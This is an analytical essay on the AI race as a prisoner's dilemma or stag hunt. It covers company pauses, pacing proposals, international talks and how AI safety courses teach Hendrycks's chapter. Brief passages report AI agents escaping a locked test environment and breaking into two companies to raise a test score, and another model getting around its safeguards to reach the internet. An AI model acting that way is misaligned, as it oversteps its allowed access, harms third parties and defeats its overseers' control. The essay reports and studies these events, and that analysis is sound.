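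Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT existed, but kept it from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic released their own chatbots within about four months. OpenAI gained by moving while others waited, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the four companies probably didn't end up worse off than if they had all waited, because all of them have done well from chatbots. Any losses probably fell on people outside the industry.

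Companies have since started holding some models back again. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In September OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but needed better safeguards against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). So competition doesn't always force a release, though a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

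In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" arm that limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In October 2025, OpenAI abolished the caps and turned the arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. Hendrycks would have predicted a move in this direction, but it fits neither game well. OpenAI was competing for investors' money, and investors would have disliked a cap on their returns even without a race.

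Former OpenAI employees who wanted to put safety first founded Anthropic, another of Hendrycks's examples. It then turned to commercial products, and in November 2026 it listed on the stock market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is no dilemma if caution attracts staff and customers, because a company then does better by being careful whatever its rivals do.

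Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei's mechanism is believable for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, but slowing down is a harder test because it requires much more.

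The textbook's last example is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested doing this when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI has never acted on this "merge-and-assist" clause, and it decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future* praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. A promise that nobody can enforce would go unused in a prisoner's dilemma, but this one is worded so loosely that it might have gone unused whatever incentives OpenAI faced.

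### Slowing down alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others carried on. In June it called for a joint pause by many companies. Fudan University describes the proposal as conditional on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping at the same time, and on others being able to verify that they had.

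A company in a stag hunt would make this offer sincerely. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might make it too, since it would also prefer a binding deal to a race and loses nothing by offering until somebody accepts. The February decision is also consistent with both games, because a company gains nothing by stopping alone in either.

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the textbook, is a party to this dispute. In November 2026 it organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. This does not make the textbook's account of Anthropic wrong, but students should know that it comes from one of Anthropic's opponents.

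OpenAI's pauses followed security failures. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that another model had got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

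OpenAI says the September pause had "a real competitive cost". Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that it would give rivals time, and thought publicity might be part of the motive. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training may have hurt OpenAI less than usual if it freed some computers for customers.

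In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no player holds back alone. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, because a company whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and new regulation. A carmaker that halts production over faulty brakes is likewise acting in its own interest. The two pauses therefore fit neither game.

### What Anthropic's delay was worth

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way, because no incident prompted it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few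 months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay did much less for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. But if research barely slowed, Anthropic also gave up little of its research lead, even if its next product comes out six weeks late.

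Investors did not seem worried that restraint would make Anthropic lose the race. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Worried investors would probably have sold, though one morning's share price is weak evidence.

Anthropic also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

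| Wait before each new model can help with research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for the first two milestones) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme danger. Six delays of 14 days would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy "an extra year or two".

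Anthropic will wait 14 days by itself, and it supports 60 to 90 days if the law binds everyone. That is roughly how a company would behave if it cared about the danger but feared falling behind. A pure prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain the 14 days unless the gain in reputation makes up for the delay, which it may well do.

### How the rivals responded

Rivals' responses to one company's pause do not clearly fit a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which the pause should have left their plans unchanged. By early September, two weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic had made temporary changes to its own pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

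That month Altman discussed a voluntary joint pause with OpenAI's staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve models more slowly. Altman backed the idea within days. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he accepted that it would have a downside.

Each company chose its own dates and gave its own reasons, so none of this was a matched pause, in which one company stops because another has. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes three proposals the industry had discussed by October and expresses doubt that all the leading developers could agree on one.

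On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The scores would be comparable only if companies calculated them on the same text. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So far the companies have no trusted checker, which might be enough if the race is a stag hunt, and no penalties, which they would also need if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

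Journalists and employees describe the race in terms that fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but that whoever slows alone risks defeat, which is also true of a stag hunt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI. The signers apparently want to slow down if others do, which could make the race a stag hunt for them. It could still be a prisoner's dilemma for their employers' investors, who may not want to slow down even if others do, since Axios puts the share of the stock market that depends on AI at roughly 40%.

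In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, De Neufville and Baum (2021) sort solutions to such problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the parties. They doubt that any one of these could solve every collective action problem in AI. The companies have mostly tried markets and self-organisation. Both companies now ask for common rules, which suggests that they don't expect voluntary restraint to go much further.

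### Talks between states

Amodei still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international deal probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause immediately to show that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as it can if China insists on racing. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, a three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of it. The pause would be worth that loss if the race is a stag hunt, where the signal could win China's trust, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

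After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also claimed that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

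An incident channel is easy to agree on because neither country wants a software fault to start a war. It fits neither game, since each side gains from accurate information whatever else the other does. Keeping people involved in military decisions is harder to agree on, because the speed of automated weapons could make this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also hard to verify, because an army can change a weapon's software after the inspectors leave. No one can tell which game the guardrails fit until the governments specify them.

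The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was a wider agreement, signed on November 9, 2026 by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

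Alerts are useful to the companies that receive them, so this part of the Paris Call resembles a stag hunt with very low stakes. A promise to slow down would have been a real test of cooperation, but if it had left out Google, Meta and both leading countries, they could easily have exploited it. Google and Meta had already signed voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024 to define the risks they would not accept, so their absence from the Paris Call doesn't show that they reject every agreement.

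### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a way for states to restrain one another without trust. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival use AI to dominate the world. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. Knowing this, each state would have little reason to seek dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build large data centres far from cities.

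The proposal would remove the reward for racing while others hold back. Whether it would work depends on how reliable the threat is. If a state has a 70% chance of noticing a rival's bid in time, and then a 70% chance of disabling it, the bid still succeeds 51% of the time. A state that valued dominance highly enough would take that chance.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the danger arrives, when a bid for dominance may look like a commercial training run. A state may start a war over a false alarm if it acts early, or be too late if it waits for certainty. Damaging a data centre may also only delay a project if its designs and researchers survive. This criticism is persuasive, and Hendrycks's own chapter supports it, since bargaining theory predicts that fear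 of a rival's growing power will lead states to attack. The arrangement looks most like a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down and both suffer if neither does.

### When competitors stopped making CFCs

Competitors have sometimes stopped a harmful practice for good. In the 1980s chemical companies sold large amounts of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that cooled refrigerators and were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years. A company that quit alone would have lost its customers to the others, but a rule that applied to every company would create a market for substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the next year, and in 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually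 joined the treaty.

For the companies, this began much like a prisoner's dilemma. For countries, the treaty made it more like a stag hunt, because it barred members from trading in CFCs with non-members. Suppose staying out saves a country 20, but costs it 5 in lost trade for each of its ten trading partners that has joined. Joining is then the better choice only if more than four partners have joined. The United States had a simpler choice, since its government expected American cuts alone to prevent enough skin cancer to justify their cost.

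AI lacks some of these advantages. Companies could replace CFCs with other gases, and nobody thought that a few months' lead in refrigeration would make a country globally dominant. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air, while a training run leaves no such trace. The closest equivalent to the treaty's trade ban would be an agreement to sell advanced AI chips only to countries that accept common limits. Very few companies can make the best chips, so this could give most countries a strong incentive to accept the limits. The incentive would be weaker for China, which makes its own chips.

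## How courses teach this material and how the chapter was received

Most introductory AI safety courses include some material on the AI race between companies and countries. Few teach Hendrycks's claim that natural selection will make AI agents selfish, and the course that accompanies his textbook does little to help students question it.

### How much time many-agent problems get

The Center for AI Safety runs a free online course on the textbook. Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, invited political scientists to join a cohort that ran from November 3, 2025 to February 1, 2026, at about five hours a week. According to the Center for AI Safety, participants spend the last four weeks on projects, which leaves about nine weeks for eight chapters. With equal time per chapter, the 84 pages on collective action would get between five and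 six hours, which is not much for a chapter that covers topics from the prisoner's dilemma to evolutionary biology.

The course website features eight prize-winning projects from two cohorts in 2025. Going by their titles, one is about detecting attacks that hijack systems of several AI agents. Two others relate to the AI race, one on China's computing power and one on the question "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" None is about evolution. The sample is small, but it suggests that the evolutionary part of the chapter is not what participants most want to work on.

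In October 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced a shorter version of the course, a free introduction to AI safety on Coursera. Hendrycks describes it as an abridged and updated version of the textbook. Its three modules cover AI's capabilities and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing it. The book's longest chapter has no module of its own, though the course presumably covers races under risks and governance.

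The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports the research field described earlier, offers a course devoted to problems among many agents, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. It takes eight weeks, at four and a half to five and a half hours a week. The course starts with game theory and large systems of agents, then covers the design of the agents and the infrastructure around them. One of its eight topics is how all this could backfire. According to the foundation's *Prioritisation*, the course keeps returning to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

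BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has taught 12,000 people, gives these problems less time. Its free 25-hour course, *AGI Strategy*, runs over five days or five weeks. The first unit, "The Race to AGI", includes a session on competition and coordination problems, followed by one on the Hugging Face incident. BlueDot Impact's March 2026 outline allotted 45 minutes to steering the race, and 85 minutes to gradual disempowerment for students who chose it from four threats. By September, the unit on threats listed loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, and gradual disempowerment no longer had a heading.

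Other groups reuse these courses, so small changes to an outline can spread widely. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum with 10 to 12 people on five Monday evenings, ending on December 21, 2026.

University courses mostly deal with making one system safe. Stanford's introduction (2025) focuses on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), robustness and evaluations. None of the 13 lecture titles in Harvard's course (2025) mentions interacting agents or natural selection, though the lectures themselves may touch on either. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), by the MIT student group MAIA, moves from machine learning and forecasts to two ways a single system can end up with the wrong goals.

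| Course | Length | Material on many agents | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, textbook course | 13 weeks, about 5 hours each | One chapter of eight | Teaches Hendrycks's argument |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 8 weeks, about 5 hours each | The whole course | Has students watch strategies evolve in a game |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | 25 hours | A session in the first unit | No session title mentions it |
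| Harvard | 13 lectures | No lecture title mentions it | No lecture title mentions it |

A short course that covers the AI race but skips evolution keeps the part of Hendrycks's chapter that has better evidence. The trend towards shorter courses may therefore be removing some of the material that critics object to, though probably unintentionally.

### Review questions and further reading

The textbook's website presents the evolutionary argument cautiously in some places and confidently in others. The Center for AI Safety's *Collective Action Problems*, which summarises the chapter, says generalized Darwinism "may also provide a useful lens". The appendix *Evolutionary Game Theory* refers to "potential" pressures that "may be operating" on developers and AI systems. One review question is why natural selection might promote selfish AI behaviour. In its model answer, the Center for AI Safety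 drops the "might" and states that evolution "will tend to produce selfish behaviour".

According to the model answer, an individual may help its relatives because they carry similar genes, but selection on AI systems acts on information, which has no such mechanism. The answer gives no reason why selfish information should lead to selfish behaviour, and the worker bee in Hendrycks's own example carries selfish information without behaving selfishly. A student who replied that an AI system could spread by serving its users would have understood the theory well, but the reply would not match the model answer.

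The questions on cooperation are better. One is how direct reciprocity, or returning favours, could go wrong between AI systems and people. The Center for AI Safety answers that cooperating with people may stop being worth the cost to an advanced AI, and that people may take too long to return a favour. The first reason is stronger, because Nowak's rule depends on costs and benefits but not on speed. If helping a person costs an AI system 1 and the returned favour is worth 1.25, helping is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting again is above 80%. If the favour is worth less than 1, helping is not worthwhile however often they meet.

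According to another model answer, group selection could lead AI systems to favour other AIs over people. The answer omits that this would happen only if AIs and humans were the competing groups.

The online reading list has eight entries, including works by Fearon, Nowak and Axelrod, Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, and Hendrycks's own 2023 paper. It also includes the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, so it has changed since Hendrycks finished the book in 2024. It still includes no work by a critic of the selection argument. Christopher Boehm's *Moral Origins* comes closest. It explains how human groups came to restrain their most selfish members, which gives students a reason to think selfishness can be suppressed, but not to doubt that selection on AI systems will produce it.

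The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes the chapter as covering game theory, bargaining, obstacles to governance and the difficulty of building cooperative AI. It doesn't mention natural selection, so people deciding whether to take the course may not know that the course includes the argument.

### The lecture on natural selection

The argument is bolder in Hendrycks's lecture slides, which Stanford's Digital Economy Lab put on its website in 2024, than in the chapter summary. He opens by claiming that advanced AIs "will be selfish". After going through the conditions for natural selection, he tells students that his argument differs from others about AI risk because only the degree of the danger is in question, not whether it will appear. Boudry and Friederich reject this inference because dog breeding meets the same conditions.

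The lecture answers at length the objection that evolution has produced plenty of cooperation among animals. Hendrycks argues that each mechanism behind this cooperation fails or backfires between AIs and people. On kin selection, he says AIs would have little reason to be kind to us because we share so little information with them, and he asks students to consider how people treat factory-farmed animals. This comparison doesn't support the point about shared information, because dogs are no more closely related to us than pigs are, and people treat the two very differently. They do so because they have different uses for each, so the comparison is better evidence for worrying about what AI systems will want from us.

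Hendrycks also covers a mechanism from the economist Herbert Simon, in which people who readily accept what their society teaches them learn many useful things and also pick up norms that make them help others. If the learning benefits a person by 5 and helping others takes away 2, that person still gains 3. Hendrycks expects this mechanism to stop working once AI systems no longer gain from exchanging information with people. Current language models are far from that point in one respect, since most of their knowledge comes from human writing.

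One of the most useful slides separates four levels of deception. At the lowest, an animal's camouflage deceives without any learning. At the second, a mockingbird learns by trial and error to fake an injury, which lures predators away from its young. At the third, a chimpanzee misleads others about where food is because it has some idea of what they believe. The fourth is self-deception, which helps to hide the truth from others. The distinction matters when AI systems are said to "deceive" people, because simple selection could produce the first kind in a program that understands nothing, while the third requires a system that models what its victims believe. A test designed to catch one could easily miss the other.

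Near the end, Hendrycks compares his view with an older one, in which the danger comes from training a single system towards the wrong objective:

| | Older view | Hendrycks's evolutionary view |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | One dominant system | Many |
| What a dangerous AI is like | An idiot savant | A selfish agent or invasive species |
| How people lose | A fanatical optimiser destroys them suddenly | Darwinian forces erode their position |
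| Misalignment | Any amount means doom | Some amount is inevitable |
| Remedy | One airtight solution | Domestication |

The table is good teaching because students can see what each view predicts. But in both columns, things end badly for people if nobody acts, and there is no third column for the view that selection under human control will mostly produce useful products. That omission makes the last row odd, because Hendrycks offers domestication as a cure, while Boudry and Friederich think developers are already doing it.

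The 2023 paper has also reached people outside AI safety. Mahler Revsine presented Hendrycks's argument to a class on deep learning in genomics at Johns Hopkins University in February 2026. Genomics researchers are a good audience for the argument because they already know how much can depend on what is inherited and how strong the selection is.

### Teaching evolution with different games

Students' conclusions about evolution depend a good deal on which game they learn it from. A student who sees only the one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which defectors take over, will find the selfish outcome natural.

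*Cooperative Agents*, the fourth part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, starts from the repeated game. It takes four and a half hours, or more than nine with the optional material. Its main exercise on evolution uses Nicky Case's *Evolution of Trust*, an interactive web page where strategies such as tit-for-tat (called "Copycat") compete and the successful ones multiply. Students then have to work out which features of the environment determined which strategies won.

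The length of the game is one such feature. With the jail terms used earlier, suppose everyone either plays tit-for-tat or always confesses. In a two-round game, tit-for-tat does better than always confessing only if it makes up more than 83% of the population, but in a 20-round game the threshold is 12%. Whether "evolution favours selfishness" is true therefore depends on how long the players expect to deal with one another.

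Another exercise in the curriculum comes close to Hendrycks's argument without using biology. Students consider whether they would choose an AI assistant that always puts the common good first or one that looks after their own interests, with the suggestion that most people and companies would want the second. Later, students assume that companies could train their agents to dislike unequal outcomes, and explain why no company would do this without outside pressure or an agreement with its rivals.

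Competition need not eliminate fair agents, though it can leave everyone worse off. Suppose pairs of agents divide 10 units. Two fair agents take 5 each. A tough agent paired with a fair one gets 7 and leaves it 3, but two tough agents never agree and get nothing. If nearly everyone has a fair agent, buyers will switch to tough ones. As tough agents become more common, they meet each other more often, and at 40% of the population they earn no more than fair agents do, so selection stops there. Everyone then averages 4.2 units instead of the 5 they would get if all agents were fair.

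The curriculum also covers opponent shaping, in which an agent takes advantage of the way another agent learns. For example, suppose Alice and Bob want to go to a concert together, but Alice prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. If they go together, each gets 2 from their own favourite or 1 from the other's. If they go separately, both get 0. Alice learns by trial and error, and Bob knows this. If Bob always goes to the Stravinsky, Alice earns 0 whenever she tries Bach and 1 whenever she gives in, so she learns to give in. Bob then gets 2 every evening and Alice gets 1, whereas taking turns would have given them an average of 1.5 each. The same method could teach a stubborn agent to cooperate, even if the person using it has no control over that agent's design, so the curriculum presents it as both a tool and a risk. Hendrycks makes a similar point with extortion in his chapter, but doesn't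 ask students to consider the benign use.

Stanford's course *How to make a moral agent* assigns part of *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, for its session on how cooperation emerged. Suppose hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after one alone gets 0, and anyone can get 3 by hunting hares. Stag hunting pays better and spreads to everyone if more than three quarters of the population hunt stags, but dies out below that share. If hunters spend half their encounters with their own type, the threshold drops to one half. The outcome therefore depends on history and the choice of partners as much as on the payoffs.

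The same course discusses the philosopher Andrew Oldenquist's argument that altruism is mentally simpler than selfishness. "Feed anyone who is hungry" is a simple rule. Someone who feeds only himself while others starve has to distinguish himself from everyone else, which takes an extra idea. The argument challenges the assumption that a mind starts out selfish and must learn to be kind. It has less force against Hendrycks because he defines selfishness by its effects, so even a liver fluke, which has no idea of itself, can be selfish.

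### Reception

Comments on the book as a whole are easy to find and mostly positive. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praised its account of the coordination problems that society has to solve, which is the closest of these comments to an endorsement of this chapter. Boaz Barak, who teaches the Harvard course, recommended the book even to readers who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments. Endorsements are weak evidence of quality because publishers print only the favorable ones, but Barak's is still informative because few blurb writers mention that readers may disagree.

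Adoption is better evidence because it takes people's time. AISIG, a student group in Groningen in the Netherlands, chose the Center for AI Safety's course for 2024–25 partly for its breadth. It then split participants into a technical group and a governance group, and gave the governance group extra case studies. So although AISIG liked the course's breadth, it found that the same syllabus didn't suit everyone.

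*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* reviews the older Introduction to ML Safety course, which included the lecture on natural selection. The reviewer, an oil and gas engineer with no experience of working in machine learning, promised a "perhaps brutally" honest review and found the safety engineering approach especially valuable. The textbook now covers that part of the course in a different chapter.

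Very little has been written about the collective action chapter itself. Cowen's post came out before the textbook, and he and Boudry and Friederich were responding to the 2023 paper. Their objections apply to the chapter wherever it repeats the paper's argument, but not to its 34 pages on game theory or its account of bargaining, which draw on much older and better established work. The objections also don't show that the chapter fails as teaching. Nobody has published a test of whether students who read it understand the argument well, or of how many could state an objection to it.

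### Whether to teach a contested claim as the expected answer

Hendrycks has a reasonable case for teaching his argument as he does. Students can't criticise an argument until they understand it, and a chapter that interrupted every step with a rebuttal would be hard to learn from. Textbooks by a single author often defend a point of view. Müller and colleagues have also published a related warning in a leading scientific journal, so the argument is no longer one man's opinion. If it is right, teachers who wait for researchers to agree may teach it too late to help.

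The case against the chapter is that the book assumes no background in AI or philosophy, so its readers are poorly equipped to notice that the part on the prisoner's dilemma is settled mathematics while the part on selfish AI is a disputed forecast. The chapter presents both in the same tone, with the same kind of review question at the end. The forecast also comes from the author's own research, and he directs the organisation that runs the course. A student who later comes across the comparison with dog breeding may feel misled and start to distrust the game theory too.

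The critics of this way of teaching have the stronger case on the review question, though not on the chapter as a whole. An author may argue for a conclusion, but students will read a model answer as what they are supposed to think. An easy fix might be to say that selection favours whatever gets an AI system copied, which can include serving people well and will include harming them where buyers don't notice the harm or don't bear it. This would keep Hendrycks's worry while showing students what it depends on. The reading list could also easily include Boudry and Friederich's paper.

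Other courses have formats that would suit the subject. Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025) teaches papers through debates between proponents and critics. In a Harvard course, a group of students presents an experiment in each lecture. Such a group could recreate Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets and observe how the payment rules determine whether careful or careless agents spread.

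Both formats take time, though. Princeton's advanced seminar meets for nearly three hours a week, while an introductory course may have five or six hours for the whole chapter, including the reading. To make room for a debate on selection, a teacher would have to cut something else, most obviously the part of the chapter on cooperation, which is much less convincing if the argument about selection is wrong.
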